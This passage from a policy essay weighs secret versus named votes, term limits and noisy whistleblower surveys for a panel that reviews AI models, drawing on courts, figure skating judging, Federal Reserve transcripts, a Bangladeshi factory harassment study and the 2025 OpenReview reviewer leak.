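If governments can see how a judge votes and also decide whether she gets another term, she has a reason to vote as they like. "The Judicial Trilemma" describes this problem, drawing on interviews with 19 current and former judges, as well as officials, at four courts. It doesn't claim that the four courts were typical or that any particular judge had given in to this pressure.

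#### Renewable terms and named votes

Judges on the International Court of Justice serve renewable nine-year terms and may sign dissents. This combination gives up some independence. It would be the worst choice for an AI panel, because the ministry could see how a member voted and then decline to renew her term.

#### Renewable terms and secret votes

The Court of Justice of the European Union combines renewable terms with secret votes. Its judges serve six-year terms, and the court issues a single judgment without revealing even how many judges disagreed. On an AI panel with these rules, the ministry could decline to reappoint a member who never read the test results, but would find it harder to drop a member for her vote.

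Even when votes are secret, other records can reveal something about members. Hermansen and Naurin, in *Shaping the bench*, point out that the EU court discloses what roles judges played in each decision, so governments may learn something about a judge they are thinking of reappointing. They argue that the record would be less informative if the court assigned cases at random. An AI panel could therefore choose its drafters by lot, but a chapter on cybersecurity might then go to someone who knows little about it.

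The World Trade Organization's appeals body had similar rules. Its members served four-year terms, renewable once, and any separate opinions were anonymous. In 2016 the United States still blocked a second term for the South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, citing reports he had worked on and questions he had asked at hearings. Each report named the three people who had handled the appeal, so the United States could hold him responsible for a joint report without knowing how he had voted.

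The EU court's advocate-general, an official who publishes a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, partly offsets the loss of transparency. Dunoff and Pollack recount that France proposed the post after the founders rejected a Dutch suggestion to allow dissents. An AI panel could similarly have an outside expert publish a signed assessment, then vote in secret. The public could compare the decision with the assessment and ask about any differences. But the coalition would know whom to pressure, so the expert would need more protection than anyone on the panel.

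#### Single terms and named votes

Since 2010 judges on the European Court of Human Rights have served a single nine-year term, and they sign their separate opinions. Governments can read the opinions but can't punish a judge for one by refusing another term.

Even if members of an AI panel could serve only a single term, the industry could still punish Member 4 afterwards. Suppose her 50% chance of punishment consists of a 30% chance that the ministry drops her and a 20% chance that AI companies stop hiring her. A single term removes the risk from the ministry but leaves the 20% risk from the companies, which is only a little below the 25% at which she falls silent when her vote can't change the result. Dunoff and Pollack concede that judges on single terms may still hope for later jobs from governments.

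#### Exceptions to the trilemma

The replies gathered in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* include counterexamples from Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, rules meant to secure independence could fail when governments or criminals were determined to pressure judges. Courts in Costa Rica and Argentina gained some independence even though their rules favoured accountability. The trilemma is therefore better treated as a warning about incentives than as a law, and it doesn't apply to a member who doesn't care about another term.

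### When figure skating hid its judges' scores

The effect of making public votes secret has been measured in figure skating. The sport had vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics. In 2002 a French judge said that the head of her national federation had pressured her to favour the Russian pair, but she later withdrew the claim. The International Skating Union responded by hiding which judge had given which mark, so that nobody could check whether a judge had kept a bargain.

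Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, notes that the change also stopped most outsiders from monitoring the judges. He couldn't see individual judges' marks after the reform either, so he compared skaters' scores with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. This difference captures both a judge's own favouritism and any votes she has traded for. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* describes data from 16 competitions between 2000 and 2002, when the judges' identities were public, and 23 events between 2002 and 2004, when they weren't.

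The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly. The union also changed other parts of the scoring system, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase, but the result doesn't support the idea that hiding the marks would end the bargains. In 2016, the union went back to showing which judge gave each mark.

Earlier work by Zitzewitz suggests why secrecy had not worked as hoped. He compared figure skating with ski jumping, where judges also favour their compatriots. Ski jumping assigned its Olympic judges centrally, and biased judges were less likely to be chosen. In figure skating they were more likely to be chosen, because their own national federations made the selection. Hiding the marks from the public did not change who selected the judges.

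Zitzewitz proposed publishing every judge's scores in a database that independent researchers could search for bias. This works when judges give thousands of marks that researchers can compare with other judges' marks for the same performance. A member of an AI panel that votes four times a year would cast only 12 votes in three years. Suppose a fair member would side with the company half the time and a biased one 70% of the time. If outsiders flagged only members who sided with the company in at least ten of the 12 votes, they would wrongly flag a fair member about 2% of the time but catch a biased one only 25% of the time.

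### When the Federal Reserve published its discussions

The Federal Reserve accidentally ran the opposite experiment. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings for years, but until October 1993 most members didn't know that the staff kept full transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the committee then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Economists can compare what members said when they thought there was no lasting record of their words with what they said once they knew that historians, reporters and future employers would read them.

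Meade and Stasavage studied this change in 2008. They found that after 1993 members were less likely to voice disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, had proposed. The transcripts were published five years after the meetings, so even a long delay did not remove the effect.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat returned to the transcripts in 2018 with software that sorts speech into topics. They compared newer members with experienced ones before and after 1993, reasoning that newer members had more of a reputation to build and so should react more strongly to the change that year. After 1993, newer members seem to have prepared better, since they covered more topics and cited more figures when they described the economy. But in the debate about what to do, they engaged less with colleagues and kept closer to the chairman's themes. Hansen and his co-authors also measured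 how far a member's topics spread to later speakers, and judged from this that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

The two studies' findings can both be true, because members can bring more evidence to a meeting and still contradict the chairman less. A fall in spoken disagreement also does not prove that anyone was silenced, because members who expect an audience may settle their differences by telephone beforehand.

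### Why the findings point in different directions

The skating evidence suggests that openness restrains bias, while the first Federal Reserve study suggests that it suppresses dissent. Skating officials hid individual marks, whereas the Federal Reserve's votes were already public and only its discussions became public in 1993. The evidence is therefore compatible with publishing votes and keeping discussions private.

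The sources of pressure differed too. In skating, the danger came from the federations that appointed the judges, while the press and the public were mostly honest observers. Secrecy kept the press and the public from seeing how each judge had scored, but the federations could still ask their judges in private. At the Federal Reserve, members seem to have worried about how they would look to outsiders, and publication let more outsiders see what they did.

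Quality is also easier to judge in skating than in setting interest rates. Several skating judges mark the same jump within seconds, so a biased mark stands out. Nobody knows immediately whether an interest rate was right, and a member who disagrees may just look foolish. Judging a new AI model is closer to setting interest rates, because a dangerous flaw may take years to appear or may never appear. But an AI panel whose members owe their seats to a ministry also has skating's problem.

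### Reporting with deliberate noise

A third approach lets people speak under their own names but makes it impossible to prove what any of them said. Suppose the panel asks 1,000 company employees whether anyone has pressed them to keep information from reviewers, and 100 answer yes. Before storing the answers, a computer randomly picks 20% of the other 900, or 180 people, and changes their "no" to "yes". The file then holds 280 "yes" answers, of which only 100, about 36%, are real. An engineer recorded as answering "yes" can point out that the computer may have changed her answer.

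The panel can still recover the true rate. If *t* is the share who really reported a concern, *g* the share of "no" answers that the computer changes and *r* the share of recorded reports, then

*r* = *t* + *g*(1 − *t*), so *t* = (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Here that gives (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10. Chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points in a survey of this size.

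The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel developed the theory behind this in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). They consider an authority that relies on a witness to learn about a wrongdoer who can threaten the witness. If the authority intervenes whenever the witness complains, each intervention reveals the complaint, so the wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate specifically for complaining. An authority that responds too readily to complaints therefore stops receiving them.

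Noise also creates a problem for a company whose threat works, which would otherwise have no one to punish. If all 1,000 employees obey the company and answer "no", the computer still records 200 reports. The company must then either punish 200 people who did as it asked or punish no one on the list and show the staff that its threat was empty.

This protection makes individual reports less reliable. Since nearly two-thirds of the reports are false, the panel can't discipline a manager over one report, but it can open an inquiry, move people to another team or compare departments. In the 2014 version of *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting people to complain, then stepping up enforcement while holding constant how much information each intervention reveals.

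#### A trial in Bangladeshi garment factories

The best field evidence comes from outside AI. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, with a 63% response rate. They asked workers whether their direct supervisors had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. Some workers answered a direct question. For others, the survey system recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, which the researchers call "hard garbling".

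| Type of complaint | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |

The increases are in what workers meant to report, after the researchers subtracted the noise. Boudreau and colleagues can't check whether each extra complaint was true, and deniability also protects a worker with a grudge. But heavy under-reporting is plausible in this industry. In an earlier community survey of garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

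The researchers also tried two gentler methods. In one, interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first. In the other, they didn't record the worker's team or supervisor. Neither method raised reporting significantly on its own. The result for the second method matters for panels that promise to keep fewer identifying details, because workers responded much more when nobody could hold their answers against them.

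In an older technique, people roll a die in private and say "yes" if certain numbers come up, whatever the truth. Frightened people can ignore the die and say "no", which makes every remaining "yes" look genuine. With hard garbling, the computer changes some answers to "yes", and respondents can't undo it.

#### Why noise suits staff surveys better than panels

Chance errors average out over hundreds of employees but not over seven panel members. Suppose the secretariat asks the seven whether they have a serious concern, changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% chance, and finds two concerns on record. This result would occur 28% of the time if nobody had a concern, 39% of the time if one member did and 33% of the time if two did, so the secretariat could hardly tell which of the three was true.

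The Bangladeshi teams were about as small, averaging seven surveyed workers each where the researchers used noise and recorded team names. Boudreau and colleagues could estimate how many teams had a victim only by combining data from many teams, and their estimates improved when they fixed the number of false complaints in advance. But fixing the number gives individuals less protection if the data leak. In a team of seven with exactly one false complaint, seven recorded complaints would mean that at least six were real.

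Noise is even worse for a binding vote. If six of seven members approve a model and the computer has a 20% chance of changing each approval to a vote for delay, the panel will delay the model about 10% of the time even though only one member wanted to. No company would accept that risk, and honest members should reject it too.

A panel can instead use a noisy survey to learn about the company it reviews. An engineer might not dare tell Member 7 that the model misbehaved in training, but she might answer a survey question about whether managers had told her to withhold results. The panel could use the results to decide which departments to look into without revealing to the company whom to dismiss. In Bangladesh, only 8% of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second, so a panel that waited for two complaints from the same team before responding could miss most of what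 the survey was meant to find.

### The OpenReview exposure

Many AI conferences referee papers through a website called OpenReview, which normally hides reviewers' names from authors. In November 2025 a software flaw exposed reviewers' names across a large part of the field. The best record is the timeline of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. On the morning of 27 November someone told ICLR that the flaw was revealing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior academics who recommend whether to accept a paper. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. An hour later ICLR learned that a file covering 10,000 of its papers was already circulating, and the next morning it found that someone had posted reviewers' names in public comments on 600 papers.

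Reviewers came under pressure immediately. ICLR reported possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and said that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. It had also heard that people might have known about the flaw since 11 November, so some of this could have begun while reviewers still thought they were anonymous. In a retrospective the following March, ICLR (2026) wrote that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores.

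ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its pre-discussion state, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name the leak had not exposed. This undid changes that reviewers had made under pressure, but also honest changes made because authors had answered their objections. The new chairs had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR considered starting again with new reviewers but decided it would be too much work, with about 76,000 reviews already written. Replacing members would be even harder for an AI panel drawn from a few dozen experts. If its members had filed dated provisional views with the secretariat, as suggested earlier to guard against isolation, the panel could at least return to a version unaffected by the pressure.

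The ICLR organisers found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was much the same as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that their response had worked. But the comparison could reveal distortion only if it was widespread. If bribes or threats had changed 100 of the 13,763 decisions, the overall pattern would still have looked normal.

Other organisers fared better because the leak came late in their review process. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), reviewers for those conferences had already finished nearly all their work, so the leak could have influenced only a few late reviews. It could still have exposed the reviewers to revenge. ACL, the computational linguists' association, threatened anyone who used the names with rejection of their papers and multi-year bans. NeurIPS's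 *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* also ruled out harassment and retaliation. These sanctions could deter researchers who wanted to publish at the conferences, but they were little threat to the outsiders ICLR had described.

Anonymity can encourage members to speak even if they aren't sure it will last. Suppose a secret process cuts Member 4's chance of punishment from 50% to 5%, and a leak would put it back at 50%. She will still speak, even with no hope of changing the result, as long as she thinks a leak is less than about 44% likely. But she can't take her vote back after a leak, which would most hurt the members who spoke only because they were promised anonymity. A panel can reduce the danger by not making or keeping records it doesn't need, such as a list that links names to paper ballots.

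### Which rules for which panel

The evidence favours publishing the names and interests of every standing panel's members and the reasons for the panel's decisions, while keeping its discussions private. Whether to publish votes depends on who can punish the members.

| Kind of body | Individual votes | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Small panel whose members need reappointment or work from the industry | Secret, with no published count | Minority reasons published unsigned, drafters chosen by lot |
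| Small panel with single terms, independent pay and legal cover | Published by name | Signed minority reasons |
| Large panel that writes reports | Numbers on each side of a disputed finding | Members may sign minority reasons |
| Large pool of reviewers who each judge a few cases | Secret, with names hidden as well | An administrator checks interests, and no one keeps names longer than necessary |
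| Employees whom a panel surveys | Answers stored with noise | Mild first responses, such as an inquiry |

A small panel should move from the arrangement in the first row to the one in the second once its members are well enough protected from retaliation. Until then, publishing their votes would show the ministry and the company whom to punish.

The main objection to the first row is that a secret ballot protects members who sell their votes as well as those who resist pressure. If Member 1 had promised his vote to the ministry in return for the chair, only he and the ministry would know. Experience in skating suggests that this risk is real, especially when the people who appoint members are also corrupting them. The panel could let a small outside body inspect its votes in confidence, similar to the review committee that the statistician John Emerson proposed for skating. But that requires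 a stored record, which someone could leak, and a dozen votes per member would rarely be enough to show a pattern.

Secret votes also raise a democratic objection. People who have to live with a panel's decision have a claim to know who made it, and a panel that hides its votes may lose the trust it needs to delay a popular product. Publishing the panel's reasons meets part of this claim, because readers can test an argument without knowing who voted for it. But the public can't vote the panel out, and a legislature that sees only the reasons doesn't know which members to replace.

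Named votes can expose individual members to travel bans and public campaigns, which no rule on terms of office can prevent. But private discussions can leave members less prepared. Newer Federal Reserve members came better prepared once they expected people to read their discussions. A panel could encourage some of that preparation by requiring each member to file a written assessment and publishing the assessments without names.

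None of these rules has been tested on an AI panel, and the people arguing over them will seldom be neutral. A company that can hurt dissenters has reason to call for named votes, while secrecy protects a member who has sold their vote. The panel should therefore choose its rule before it knows whose model it will review first. If it later changes the rule, it should let existing members leave before the new one takes effect.
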